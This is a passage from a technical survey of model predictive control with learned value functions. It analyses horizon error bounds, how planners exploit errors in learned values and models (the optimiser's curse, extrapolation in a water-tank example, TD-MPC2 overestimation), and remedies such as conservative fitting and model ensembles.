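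The third step assumes that the controller carries out all H inputs before it plans again. Sikchi and colleagues make this simplification in their proof, but MPC applies only the first input. For MPC, the corresponding bound is 2γᴴε/(1 − γ). Li, Karapetyan and colleagues (2022) obtain this form in *Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control* as a special case of a bound for linear systems, and note that it matches a classical result.

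It also follows from the one-step bound. MPC chooses the same first input as a one-step controller whose value function comes from planning the other H − 1 steps, with V̂ at their end. That function is within γᴴ⁻¹ε of V⋆, and inserting this smaller error into the one-step bound gives the result. For γ = 0.99, the two bounds are far apart:

| Horizon H | All H inputs before replanning | First input only (MPC) |
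|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198ε | 198ε |
| 10 | 18.9ε | 181ε |
| 50 | 3.06ε | 121ε |

The lower figures do not always hold for MPC. Suppose there is a junction between the shelf and the dock, and V̂ is 99 at the junction and 101 at the shelf and the dock. With H = 2, waiting and then moving to the junction has a planned cost of 100.92, while driving through to the dock has a planned cost of 100.98. The controller therefore waits, discards the rest of the plan, and makes the same choice at every later step. Its loss is again 190, although the bound for complete plans is 98.5. A controller that carried out both planned inputs would wait only once and lose 1.9.

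### Value error against model error

A longer horizon relies less on V̂ and more on the model. Sikchi and colleagues measure model error by ε_m, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real system assign to any set of next states. Their term is

C = ε_m · [ ℓ_max · (1·γ + 2·γ² + … + (H−1)·γᴴ⁻¹) + H·γᴴ·V_max ],

where ℓ_max is the highest stage cost and V_max the highest value of V̂. The factors 1, 2, …, H appear because a prediction t steps ahead can be off by up to t·ε_m.

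C grows with H, but a controller that carries out complete plans also makes fewer of them. If V_max equals ℓ_max/(1 − γ), the highest discounted total possible, the two effects cancel exactly. The model term is then 2γℓ_maxε_m/(1 − γ)² for every horizon. If V_max is lower, for example because tasks end quickly, the model term grows with H and there is a real trade-off. The next table gives the whole bound for γ = 0.99, ℓ_max = 1, V_max = 10 and an exact solver:

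| Horizon H | ε = 0.1, ε_m = 0.0001 | ε = 0.1, ε_m = 0.001 | ε = 0.01, ε_m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 27.9 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 60.2 |

With a very good model, the fifty-step horizon has the lowest bound of the three. With a model ten times worse, ten steps give a lower bound than fifty. With a good V̂ and a poor model, a single step gives the lowest bound.

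For MPC, the divisor is again 1 − γ instead of 1 − γᴴ. This multiplies the figures for H = 10 by 9.6 and those for H = 50 by 39.5, so the one-step controller has the lowest bound in every column. Experiments do not support a one-step horizon as general advice. In the pendulum test of Jordana and colleagues, for instance, longer horizons slightly lowered the cost.

Sikchi and colleagues also added a planner to value functions that two offline algorithms had learned from D4RL's locomotion logs. Average scores rose by 16% for the first algorithm and 29% for the second, but the gains varied widely. The first algorithm's score rose from 65.7 to 85.8 on the moderately skilled hopper's log and only from 41.1 to 41.5 on the running robot's log. The planner also stayed close to the learned policy and penalised plans on which several learned models disagreed, so lookahead may not account for the whole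 improvement.

*Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor, 2019) analyzes a planner that improves its values over repeated attempts at an undiscounted task of T steps, with stage costs between 0 and 1. If every value update is off by up to ε, a loss of up to 2Tε/H per attempt remains. If the errors in the model's next-state probabilities add up to at most ε_P, the remaining loss is up to T(T − 1)ε_P, whatever the horizon. In a 200-step task, increasing H from 10 to 50 lowers the bound for value errors from 40ε to 8ε, while the bound for model errors stays at 39,800ε_P. The planner looks ahead to fixed checkpoints H steps apart, and the paper leaves the moving horizon of MPC to future work.

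No one-step measure, including ε_m, fully captures how useful a model is for planning. A planner may still work well with a deterministic model that predicts a robot's next position one millimetre off. But ε_m for that model is 1, its worst possible value, because the predicted and actual positions never coincide.

The model with the lowest one-step error can still be useless for planning. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) shows this with a simple shooting game in which the available models could predict everything except how the bullseyes on the targets moved. In the model with the lowest one-step error, the first mistakes produced images unlike any in the training data, which led to more mistakes. After a few steps, the predicted targets had usually vanished, so the model could not be used to plan. Another model made the same one-step errors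 on real images but then returned to reasonable predictions, and it was useful for planning.

### Largest errors and average errors

An analyst can measure the average error of V̂ on held-out logs, but the bounds depend on the largest error over all states, including unlogged ones. In the corridor with the dead-end siding, V̂ could be exact at every logged state while ε was at least 4 − 1 = 3. Held-out logs from the same operators would not reveal this error, because they contain no carts in the siding either.

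The bounds also measure error against V⋆, while many estimators approximate the cost-to-go of another policy. For example, an exact fit to the slow cart driver's cost-to-go has an error of 3 in cell 3, although it led to the right decision.

In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured value errors from 15% to over 2,000% in four simulated tasks. They also adapted the H-step bound to a V̂ that approximates the current policy's cost-to-go. After many rounds of evaluation and improvement, the value term in this bound has an extra factor of (1 + γ²)/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99 this factor is about 19,800, so the bound is rarely informative in practice.

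Other bounds replace the largest error with an average over the relevant states. Talvitie proves one for a planner that estimates costs by simulating a fixed policy in a learned model. Averaged over starting states, the planner's loss relative to any chosen policy is at most 4/(1 − γ) times a weighted average of the value errors, plus a term for the planner's own limitations. Half of the weight falls on the states and inputs that the new controller visits. The other half falls on the states that the comparison policy visits, partly with that policy's inputs and partly with those the new controller would choose there. To use the bound, the analyst has to know the error in the states that the new controller visits, but the log may contain few of them before deployment.

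The *concentrability coefficient* is the highest ratio of how often a controller could visit any state and input pair to how often that pair occurs in the log. The mean squared error that the controller encounters is at most this coefficient times the mean squared error on the log. If a junction makes up 1% of the log but 25% of the new controller's operation, and no other ratio is higher, the coefficient is 25. A mean squared error of 0.04 on the log can then become 1, which raises the typical error from 0.2 to 1.

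If the controller can use an input that never occurs in the log, such as the service door that no operator tried, the ratio has a zero in the denominator, so the coefficient is infinite and there is no bound. More data from operators who never use the door would not change this.

Sikchi and colleagues use such a coefficient in a second version of their theorem. The coefficient must cover every possible policy, even those the controller would never follow. This version replaces the worst-case model error with an error on the data, multiplied by the square root of the coefficient. The value error ε is still a maximum over all states.

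### Lookahead as a Newton step

In practice, the losses are often far below these bounds. Li and colleagues explain this with an idea from a 2022 book by the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas. Newton's method solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent at the current guess and solving that simpler problem. The actual cost-to-go of a one-step controller that uses V̂ equals the result of one Newton step on the Bellman equation, starting from V̂. Close to the solution, the error after a Newton step is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it, so a small error becomes much smaller.

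For a system with next state x + u, stage cost x² + u² and no input limit, the optimal cost-to-go is 1.618x², where 1.618 solves p = 1 + p/(1 + p). If the learned value function V̂ is 3x², which is 85% too high, the one-step controller applies u = −0.75x. Its total cost is 1.667x², only 3% above the optimum. The tangent to 1 + p/(1 + p) at p = 3 also crosses the line y = p at 1.667.

With H = 2, the planner first applies the Bellman equation to V̂, which lowers its coefficient from 3 to 1.75, and takes the Newton step from there. The total cost is 1.619x², or 0.06% above the optimum. A longer horizon therefore gives the Newton step a better starting point.

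An optimistic error can be much more harmful. If V̂ is 0 everywhere, the input with the lowest estimated cost is u = 0, so the state never changes and the total cost is infinite. In terms of Newton's method, the tangent at p = 0 is 1 + p, which never equals p.

The squared-error bound of Li and colleagues assumes linear dynamics, a quadratic stage cost and an exact model. It also requires V̂ to satisfy the decrease condition for terminal costs in every state, which rules out any V̂ below V⋆. The bound contains a constant that can be very large if the controller barely stabilises the system.

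Li and colleagues compared the bounds with actual losses in simulation. For a system with two state variables, they used a terminal cost matrix 2.5 times as large as the optimal one. With H = 3, the loss was about 0.001, while the tightest of their three bounds was 9.8. For a system with four state variables and a matrix more than four times as large as the optimal one, the loss at H = 20 was below 10⁻⁷, while the tightest bound was 248.

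### Which bounds hold under constraints

The derivation of the H-step value term requires only that the optimal plan be admissible and that V⋆ be finite where plans end. Input limits therefore leave the value terms unchanged. State limits make V⋆ infinite in some states, but the value terms still hold if every plan ends in Ω, ε is the largest error within Ω, and the model is exact. They can fail if the designer replaces Ω with a smaller terminal set, because this may exclude the optimal plan. The model-error term does not carry over to hard state limits because it assumes that a wrong prediction adds only a limited amount to the cost. Under hard limits, a wrong prediction can take the system to a state with no admissible continuation.

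One of the bounds of Li and colleagues covers state and input limits without discounting, and also nonlinear systems for which an optimal policy exists. If V̂ satisfies the decrease condition,

loss from x ≤ V̂(x_H) − V⋆(x_H),

where x_H is the state that the optimal policy reaches from x after H steps. V̂ then only has to be accurate at that one state. Outside the terminal set V̂ counts as infinite, so the bound is useful only if the optimal trajectory is inside the set by then.

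In the small system with inputs between −1 and 1, V̂ = 3x² and H = 1, the backup u = −0.75x respects the input limit for x between −1.33 and 1.33, and this interval can serve as the terminal set. From x = 2 the optimal policy moves to 1, so the bound on the loss is 3 − 1.618 = 1.38, while the actual loss is 0.05.

Because such losses are small, a designer can make V̂ inaccurate on purpose. Li and colleagues computed a terminal cost with the penalty on inputs set to 50 times its true value. This makes the backup controller act more gently and respect the limits in a larger region. In the example with two state variables and H = 3, plans existed from practically every state with a finite optimal cost, and the total cost was at most 0.35% above the optimum.

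For one-step control of linear systems with state and input limits, He, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Linear Systems*, give a condition on the relative error. They ensure feasibility separately, by requiring the next state to stay in an invariant set. Let ζ be the largest value of |V̂(x)/V⋆(x) − 1| over the states in that set. The system converges to the target if

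(1 − ζ²)/ζ > 2 · max V̂(x)/(xᵀQx),

where xᵀQx is the part of the stage cost that depends on the state. If a state limit keeps the small system between −10 and 10, this allows errors of up to about 11% in either direction. The condition is stricter than necessary, because V̂ = 1.618x² worked well although it is 59% too low at x = 10.

He and colleagues also show how to compute an upper limit on ζ. In their problem, both V̂ and V⋆ consist of quadratic pieces. They check at least one state in every region where both functions are single quadratics, then use the slopes and curvatures to cover the states in between. This requires a known model and optimal costs at chosen states, which an operating log does not provide.

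## Why optimisation leads the controller to where the value is wrong

The bounds above depend on the largest error of V̂ in any state. Large errors matter even if the controller visits few states and most of the errors there are small, because the optimiser minimises an estimated cost, which is the true cost plus an error. Among options of similar true cost, it therefore tends to choose the one that V̂ underestimates most. Such underestimates come from chance, from extrapolation beyond the log, and from bootstrapping, which carries errors from one fit to the next.

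### The lowest of many estimates

Suppose a controller compares ten inputs with the same true cost, and each cost estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Because the true costs are equal, the lowest estimate is the one with the most negative error, and on average it is about 1.5σ too low. With 1,000 inputs, it is about 3.2σ too low. Choosing that input does no harm here, since all the inputs are equally good, but the controller underestimates its cost.

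The controller's choice gets worse when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose operators used one input thousands of times, so its cost of 10 is well known. Ten other inputs each have a true cost of 11, but operators tried them so rarely that the estimates have errors with σ = 1. A single such estimate falls below 10 in 16% of cases. With ten equally accurate estimates to choose from, at least one falls below 10 in 82% of cases, and the controller then picks a worse input.

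Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for planners. If errors in the estimated costs are independent of the true costs and have scale σ, the plan that looks best among N has an average true cost at most 2σ√(2 log N) above that of the best plan. The bound is 4.3σ for ten plans and 7.4σ for 1,000. Only the part of the error that differs between plans affects which plan is chosen.

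The formula assumes that the plans are chosen before their values are estimated. Real planners sample more plans near those that already look good, so Jia and colleagues treat the formula as a prediction to test, not a guarantee. A smooth V̂ has the opposite effect to this sampling, because neighbouring states share most of their error and 1,000 similar plans therefore count as far fewer than 1,000 independent estimates.

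### A tank filled beyond its records

Extrapolation can cause much larger errors than chance. Suppose a controller fills a water tank overnight for use the next day. Tonight the level is 2. Adding u units costs 0.2u², and a hard limit keeps the level at or below 5. The log covers levels up to 3. In that range the next day's cost is 10 − 2x, where x is the level after filling, because each stored unit saves buying water at the daytime price. Above 3, operators have to drain and treat the surplus, so the true cost is 4 + 6(x − 3), but the log does not show this.

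A straight line fits the logged costs perfectly, so the controller uses V̂(x) = 10 − 2x at every level. Each extra unit seems to save 2, and the cost of adding one more unit only reaches 2 at u = 5. Without the limit, the controller would therefore fill the tank to 7. With the limit, it stops at 5:

| Fill to level | Estimated total | True total | True total after demand falls |
|---|---|---|---|
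| 2 (do nothing) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 17.8 | 11.8 |

The controller predicts a cost of 1.8 but incurs 17.8, almost three times the cost of doing nothing. Stopping at level 3 would have cost 4.2. The controller broke no constraint, and its model of the filling was exact. The plan ends at the constraint because a straight line has no minimum, so only the filling cost or a limit can stop the controller. The limit reduced the cost, since level 7 would have cost 33, but it is set to prevent an overflow and lies well beyond the levels in the log.

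A more flexible function would not necessarily help, because a ReLU network, for example, also continues in a straight line beyond its last kink. Requiring V̂ to be convex would not help either, because the extended line and the true cost are both convex. If V̂ instead stayed at 4 for all levels above 3, the controller would stop at level 3, because filling further would only add cost. The straight and flat extensions fit the log equally well, so the controller's decision depends on a modelling choice that cannot be checked against the log.

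In this example, the input may be familiar. Operators may often have added three units to an empty tank, which brings it to level 3, but they never recorded level 5. *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) traces overestimated values to unseen states as well as unseen inputs. For a controller with a correct model f, the states matter most because it evaluates V̂ at them.

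Keeping the controller within the logged levels would have prevented this loss, but it does not protect against environment-induced shift. Suppose demand falls, so that stored water needs upkeep but saves nothing, and the day's cost becomes 2x. A controller restricted to levels up to 3 fills the tank to 3. The predicted cost is again 4.2, but the actual cost is 6.2, whereas doing nothing would have cost 4. The log may contain thousands of days at level 3, but they all date from before demand fell.

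### How later fits copy the error

Bootstrapping carries errors from unlogged states to logged ones. In the original tank example, fitted Q-iteration would use the lowest estimated total as the target for an evening at level 2. That target is 1.8, but the best achievable cost is 4.2, so the value at level 2 becomes 2.4 too low, even if level 2 is the most common state in the log.

This can distort decisions earlier in the day. Suppose a neighbouring plant offers in the afternoon to supply the next day's water for 3. The controller should accept, because using the tank would cost at least 4.2. But it compares 3 with 1.8, so it declines the offer, fills the tank to 5, and incurs a cost of 17.8.

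Selecting the minimum adds to the error in every round, even without extrapolation. Suppose each state offers ten equally good inputs, γ is 0.99, and every fit adds new independent errors with standard deviation σ. The first bootstrapped targets are about 1.5σ too low on average. The next fit is trained on these targets, and taking the minimum lowers them again. After ten rounds the targets are 14.6σ too low, and the gap approaches 152σ as rounds continue.

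If V̂ overestimates every state by the same amount, the ranking of inputs does not change. But the overestimate is larger in states with more options or noisier estimates, which can change the ranking and steer the controller toward those states.

### Errors that the planner's own data do not correct

A learner that can act has an advantage over an analyst with a fixed log. If V̂ is too low in some state, the controller goes there, incurs the true cost, and the next fit corrects the estimate. This correction can fail, however, even with millions of new records. TD-MPC2, a widely used method, learns a dynamics model, a stage-cost model, an estimate Q̂ and a policy π̂ while it controls a simulated robot. It repeats the following cycle:

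1. The planner samples 512 input sequences of three steps each. It scores them by their predicted stage costs plus Q̂ at the end, with π̂ supplying the last input. It then samples again around the best sequences, six times in all, and applies the first input of the result.
2. The new transition joins the training data.
3. Training moves Q̂(x, u) towards ℓ(x, u) + γQ̂(x⁺, π̂(x⁺)).
4. Training adjusts π̂ towards inputs with a low Q̂.

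Lin and colleagues compared the learned values with the average result of 100 runs in which π̂ controlled the robot without the planner:

| Task | Number of inputs | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |
| Humanoid with hands, "slide" task | 61 | 746% |

All four errors are optimistic. They are larger for robots with more inputs, but the errors on the two humanoid tasks differ by a factor of almost three, so the number of inputs does not fully explain their size.

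Lin and colleagues attribute the errors to a mismatch between the planner and π̂. The training data contain the planner's inputs, but the target in step 3 requires Q̂ for the input that π̂ would choose. If the planner never applies that input, the data contain no cost against which to check the estimate. Step 4 makes this worse, because training π̂ to minimise Q̂ steers it towards inputs whose cost Q̂ underestimates. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) gives the same explanation.

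They illustrate the problem with a planner that looks one step ahead on a small graph of six states, two of them end states. In a version with costs, end state A could have a true cost of 3, which V̂ predicts correctly, and end state B a true cost of 8, which V̂ predicts as 1. From a start on the left, moving to A costs 1 and moving to B costs 6. The planner compares 4 with 7 and correctly goes to A. It never visits B, so V̂(B) stays at 1. From a start on the right, moving to A costs 4 and moving to B costs 2. The planner now compares 7 with 3, goes to B, and incurs a total cost of 10.

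A controller that followed V̂ alone would also have gone to B from the left, and its first visit would have corrected the estimate. The planner rightly avoids B from the left, so the error remains and leads it to choose badly on the right.

A single start on the right would also reveal the true cost of B, so the graph explains why correcting the error is delayed but not why the error persists. Lin and colleagues argue that errors also accumulate, because the data contain fewer of the situations that π̂ would reach as the planner and π̂ diverge. Their theorems do little to establish the size of this effect. For γ = 0.99 and three steps, their upper bound allows the performance gap between the planner and π̂ to grow 66-fold from one round to the next. A second theorem gives the minimum difference in behaviour that a gap implies, but even the largest possible gap guarantees only a 0.5% difference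 in their input probabilities in some state.

The experiments are more convincing. When Lin and colleagues trained π̂ to stay close to the planner's recorded inputs, the value errors shrank on all four tasks, and the average score on 13 humanoid tasks more than doubled. They also varied the horizon on the humanoid running task. With a one-step horizon, the error grew almost linearly over two million training steps. With a three-step horizon, it grew faster at first and then more slowly, and the robot ran better.

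### When planning makes up for a wrong value

TD-MPC2 often controls well despite these errors. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) attributes much of TD-MPC2's performance in difficult locomotion tasks to online planning, even though the planner's terminal value is that of the weaker policy π̂. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) compares TD-MPC2 with and without its planner on 12 simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The planner raised the score on 11 of them.

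The H-step bound explains little of this benefit, because for MPC with γ = 0.99 the bound is only 2% lower with three steps than with one. A more likely explanation is that many errors cancel. If V̂ is too low by a similar amount at the end of every plan, the stage costs within the horizon can still rank the plans correctly.

Planning can also make a controller worse, as Chang and colleagues found with MR.Q. This method has a similar model and value function to TD-MPC2 but normally acts without a planner. Adding TD-MPC2's planner lowered its score on all 12 tasks, and on four of five tasks from Gym, an older benchmark. Prediction accuracy does not explain why planning hurt MR.Q but helped TD-MPC2. In the humanoid standing task, planning lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points, on a scale up to 1,000, and raised TD-MPC2's by 234, even though the predicted value of a plan was off by about 4 for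 MR.Q and about 41 for TD-MPC2.

The direction of the errors explains the results better. Lin and colleagues had measured V̂ against the results of π̂, so part of the gap they found could reflect that the planner is better than π̂. Chang and colleagues measured V̂ against the planner's results instead, and found that adding planning to MR.Q still made V̂ overestimate them in nearly every task. The overestimate was smallest in the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, the only one where planning helped MR.Q. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its errors were still high in the five tasks where its planner did harm. When Chang and colleagues reduced the overestimation and kept the planner, the new method outperformed MR.Q on three of four groups of tasks. This suggests that overestimation causes the harm, although they changed a few other settings too.

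Some errors are pessimistic. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2's value function on a stronger controller's decisions in a task where a simulated dog has to run. When TD-MPC2 had trained without its planner, it greatly overestimated the cost of these good decisions and predicted nearly the same value for every run. The errors were much smaller when it had trained with the planner. Data from the planner therefore improve V̂ for the decisions the planner makes, but V̂ can remain far too optimistic for decisions that only π̂ would make.

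Planning compensates for value errors if the stage costs within the horizon already separate good plans from bad ones and V̂ has similar errors at the ends of the plans. It also helps if the training data cover the states where plans end, as with the robot arm that had to get over a rod. Planning amplifies the errors if they differ more between plans than the true costs do. In the tank example, level 5 scores better than level 3 only because of V̂. A planner that computed the next day's cost from a correct model would stop at level 3.

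### Planner overfitting

An optimiser can exploit errors in the dynamics model in the same way as errors in V̂. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) call this *planner overfitting*, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its training data. They build on Jiang and colleagues (2015), who found that a controller with an inaccurate model can do better if it plans less far ahead.

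Arumugam and colleagues repeated that experiment with random problems of ten states and two inputs. They estimated a model from 5 to 50 short runs, computed the best policy for it at each of various discount factors, and evaluated each policy in the true problem with γ = 0.99. Planning with an intermediate discount factor gave the lowest loss, and the best factor rose as the model improved with more data.

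One reason is that a planner with more policies to choose from has more chances to pick one that only looks good. With a discount factor γ of 0, only the immediate cost matters, so errors in the predicted next state cannot affect the policy. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal for some possible model. In the random problems, their number grew from 1 to about 20. In the accompanying bound, however, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) matters much more than the number of policies, because the horizon is squared while the number of policies is inside a logarithm.

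A flawed model can also predict states that cannot exist. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studies this in the shooting game described earlier. The model predicted each pixel from a small neighbourhood that did not include a bullet below the target, so it produced images that never occur in the game. Logged data cannot include such an image or its cost. Even a cost function that is exact in every real state can assign it any number, and planning with such a function could fail badly in the paper's experiments. A terminal value V̂(x(H)) can be wrong in the same way if the model predicts an impossible x(H).

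Better models reduce these problems but do not eliminate them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another under the model but lower on the real system. The paper proves that, for problems with finitely many states and inputs, practically every imperfect model is exploitable if the controller can choose from a continuous range of policies. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases where all policies perform equally.

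The proof shows that the model ranks some pair of policies wrongly, but the two may differ by a negligible amount, and an optimiser need not choose the worse one. The paper therefore also bounds the size of such reversals. Suppose stage costs lie between 0 and 1, and the model's next-state probabilities are off by at most 0.1%. With γ = 0.99, total costs can reach 100. One policy's total cost may then be almost 9 lower than another's under the model but almost 9 higher on the real system, and no larger reversal is possible. Ruling out reversals larger than 1 requires an effective horizon of at most about 33 steps, which means a γ of at most about 0.97.

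### Longer searches, worse plans

In 2026, several groups measured this effect in planners that use *world models*, learned models that predict future camera images or their features. The cost in these experiments is the distance between the predicted outcome and an image of the goal, so they do not test a learned cost-to-go directly. However, the planner still minimises a true cost plus an error.

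In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied the cross-entropy method, a common sampling planner. In each iteration, it sampled 300 plans, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and sampled the next plans around them. The researchers carried out the current plan after every iteration to see whether it reached the goal. In the Wall task, where a point has to pass through a door into another room, the share of successful plans peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

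After 30 iterations, the planner failed on 52% of the problems it had solved earlier. In all 61 problems where a comparison was possible, it had replaced a successful plan with a failing one that had a lower cost under the model's predictions.

Keeping every input within the recorded range reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16%, because few of the inputs had been outside the range. Instead, the planner had combined familiar inputs into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

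Checking the plan's predicted end state did not help either. For almost all failing plans, that state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. A controller can therefore appear to stay within the support of the training data while the real system leaves it. Any test that compares planned states with the log is only as reliable as the model that predicts those states.

The problem is common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. On Wall, part of the cause was that the recorded positions in the training data did not match the images. After retraining on corrected positions, the model reached a success rate of 82%. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) offers weaker evidence for the same effect. A learned planner succeeded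 9, 8 and 7 times with 4, 8 and 12 planning updates respectively, but all the changes came from one of eight scenes.

A planner can also fail because it searches too little. Chang and colleagues give an extreme example in which only one of ten inputs leads forward at each step and the other nine lead to a dead end. Even with a perfect model and value function, the chance that 1,000 random plans include the right sequence is 63% for three steps and about one in ten million for ten.

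Jia and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure by taking a plan that is known to work and computing its cost with the planner's own model. If this cost is lower than that of every plan the planner tried, the search was too short. Otherwise, the planner chose a bad plan because of errors in the estimated cost. In PushT, a task where a robot pushes a block into position, 17 of 20 failures came from too little search. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, the known solution never had a lower cost than the plan the planner chose.

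The cost function worked well on Metaworld when applied to the images that the robot actually reached. It separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the predicted images, it scored 0.54. Searching four times as long improved the real outcome only in tasks where the search had been too short. When Jia and colleagues made the PushT models less precise, the failures there also came mostly from wrong estimates, so the cause of failure depends on the size of the errors as well as the task.

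The two studies seem to disagree about Wall, where Jia and colleagues attribute 19 of 25 failures to insufficient search. But they caution that a longer search may still fail in these cases, because it may also find more plans with underestimated costs. Tian and colleagues also found large differences between models on this task. With the cross-entropy method, the planner lost 52% of its solved problems with one model and 14% with another.

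Data from the planner's own mistakes can correct these errors. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner exploited a model that predicted that a robot would pick up a cube even when its grip had missed. The researchers ran the planner, added its failed attempts to the training data, and retrained both the model and the planner. On the harder tasks, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The added data included the outcomes of the decisions that the model had misjudged, whereas TD-MPC2's data lack the outcomes of the inputs of π̂. An operating log contains no failed attempts by the new controller, because that controller has not yet made any mistakes.

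## Keeping the controller near its data and checking the learned value

More training on the same log cannot correct a V̂ that is too low outside the log's support. Designers can keep the controller near the logged data by adding a penalty to the estimated cost or by restricting the controller's decisions. They can also test V̂ before deploying the controller and while it runs.

The water tank shows what a penalty has to achieve. The log covers levels up to 3, and V̂(x) = 10 − 2x predicts savings above that level that do not exist. Suppose the designer adds p to the estimated cost for every unit above level 3. From level 2, the controller keeps filling until the cost of one more unit, 0.4u, reaches the remaining saving of 2 − p, or until the tank reaches its limit of 5:

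| Penalty p | Final level | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.8 | 17.8 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 14.25 |
| 1.4 | 3.5 | 4.15 | 7.45 |
| 1.6 or more | 3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

A penalty of 1 cancels half of the predicted saving but leaves most of the damage. With a penalty of 1.6, the controller stops at level 3, but only if it starts from level 2. If the tank is already at level 3, the first extra drop adds almost no cost, and the controller can still fill to level 4. The true cost is then 10.2, compared with 4 for doing nothing. To prevent this, the penalty must be at least 2.

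The right penalty weight depends on the slope of the true cost above level 3, which cannot be determined from the log. In the example, the cost rises by 6 per unit there, so a weight of 8 would make V̂ exact. If the tank could store more water without extra treatment, V̂ would already be exact and the right weight would be 0. A controller with a weight of 2 would then stop at level 3 every night, at a cost of 4.2, although filling to 5 would cost only 1.8. Nobody would notice the 2.4 lost to pessimism, because the controller would never produce records from above level 3.

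### Pessimistic fitting

Conservative Q-learning builds the penalty into the fit. Chen and colleagues give its objective in their work on conservative state values. With the signs reversed for costs, it minimises

½ · (average of (Q̂(x, u) − target)² over the log) + α · (average of Q̂ over recorded inputs − average of Q̂ over inputs from μ).

The policy μ proposes inputs that the log may lack, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The second term lowers the estimated cost of recorded inputs and raises that of μ's inputs. If Q̂ is a table, the minimum is at

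Q̂(x, u) = target + α · (μ(u|x)/b(u|x) − 1),

where b(u|x) is the share of visits to x in which the behaviour policy chose u.

At the cart's junction, operators took the ramp and the lift equally often, at costs of 1 and 5. If μ always takes the ramp, the estimates become 1 + α for the ramp and 5 − α for the lift. With α above 2, the lift has the lower estimated cost, even though the ramp cost less in the log. If μ also proposes the service door, which no operator tried, b is 0 for the door and the table has no finite solution. With a neural network, the penalty for the door then depends on how the network generalises.

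Chen and colleagues consider conservative Q-learning often too pessimistic in practice. They propose a competing method, but the junction example shows how this can happen even with well-recorded inputs. Their own method penalises states instead:

V̂(x) = target + α · (d(x)/d_log(x) − 1).

Here d_log(x) is state x's share of the log, and d(x) is its share of a sample of states. If a state makes up 1% of the log and 25% of the sample, its estimated cost rises by 24α. To draw the sample, the method starts from logged states, applies the current policy's inputs and predicts one step ahead with a learned model. The fit therefore raises the estimated cost in a narrow band around the log.

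Penalising states suits a controller with a known model f, but the band of penalised states may be too narrow for a planner. With a horizon of ten steps, a plan can end ten steps away from the nearest logged state, where training may never have applied a penalty. In the tank, if the policy in training added at most one unit at a time, the sample would reach level 4, but the solver can reach level 5.

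Chen and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the average of V̂ over the sampled states is at least the average true cost. V̂ can still be far too low at a single state. The proof also requires every sampled state to occur in the log, so it does not cover level 5 of the tank.

Bootstrapping makes the penalty accumulate over time. The resulting policy minimises the sum of two terms: its expected cost in a model estimated from the log, and α/(1 − γ) times the average of d/d_log − 1 over the states it visits. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each unit of that average adds 10 to the sum. Chen and colleagues set a budget instead of fixing α. Training raises α when the estimated cost of the sampled states is lower than that of the logged ones by more than the budget, and lowers α otherwise. Choosing the budget, like choosing α, requires the analyst to judge how much better unlogged states could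 plausibly be.

Chen and colleagues report better results than methods based on conservative Q-values on D4RL's locomotion and robot-hand tasks. Newer methods also try to measure where a model is unreliable instead of penalising everything outside the log equally. *VIPO*, the 2025 method described earlier, does this using the gap between two estimates of the same value.

### Disagreement between models

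A designer can train several models on the same log and treat their disagreement as a sign of missing data. For offline use, Sikchi and colleagues score each plan by

average of J over K models + w · standard deviation of J over K models,

where J is the planned cost, including V̂ at the end, under one of K learned dynamics models. For limits that the controller must respect, they are stricter. A plan is acceptable only if its predicted violations stay within the allowance under every one of the models. In a simulation of a small car that had to drift round a circle, this controller combined high performance with the fewest violations during training.

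The members of an ensemble can agree and all be wrong. In *Model-Based Offline Planning* (Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, 2021), for example, the members learn from the same data and differ only in their random initial weights. They therefore have the same gaps in their data and share the network's tendencies to extrapolate in particular ways. In the tank example, all logged costs lie exactly on one line. Ten straight-line fits would all predict a cost of 0 at level 5, so their standard deviation would be zero even though the true cost is 16.

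Noise in the log would make the fits disagree somewhat, but the size of the disagreement would be a poor guide to the size of the error. Suppose three fits all predict a cost of 4 at level 3 and have slopes of −1.8, −2 and −2.2. At level 5 they predict 0.4, 0 and −0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Stopping the controller at level 3 would require a w of at least 8, and raising the estimate at level 5 to the true cost would require a w of 40.

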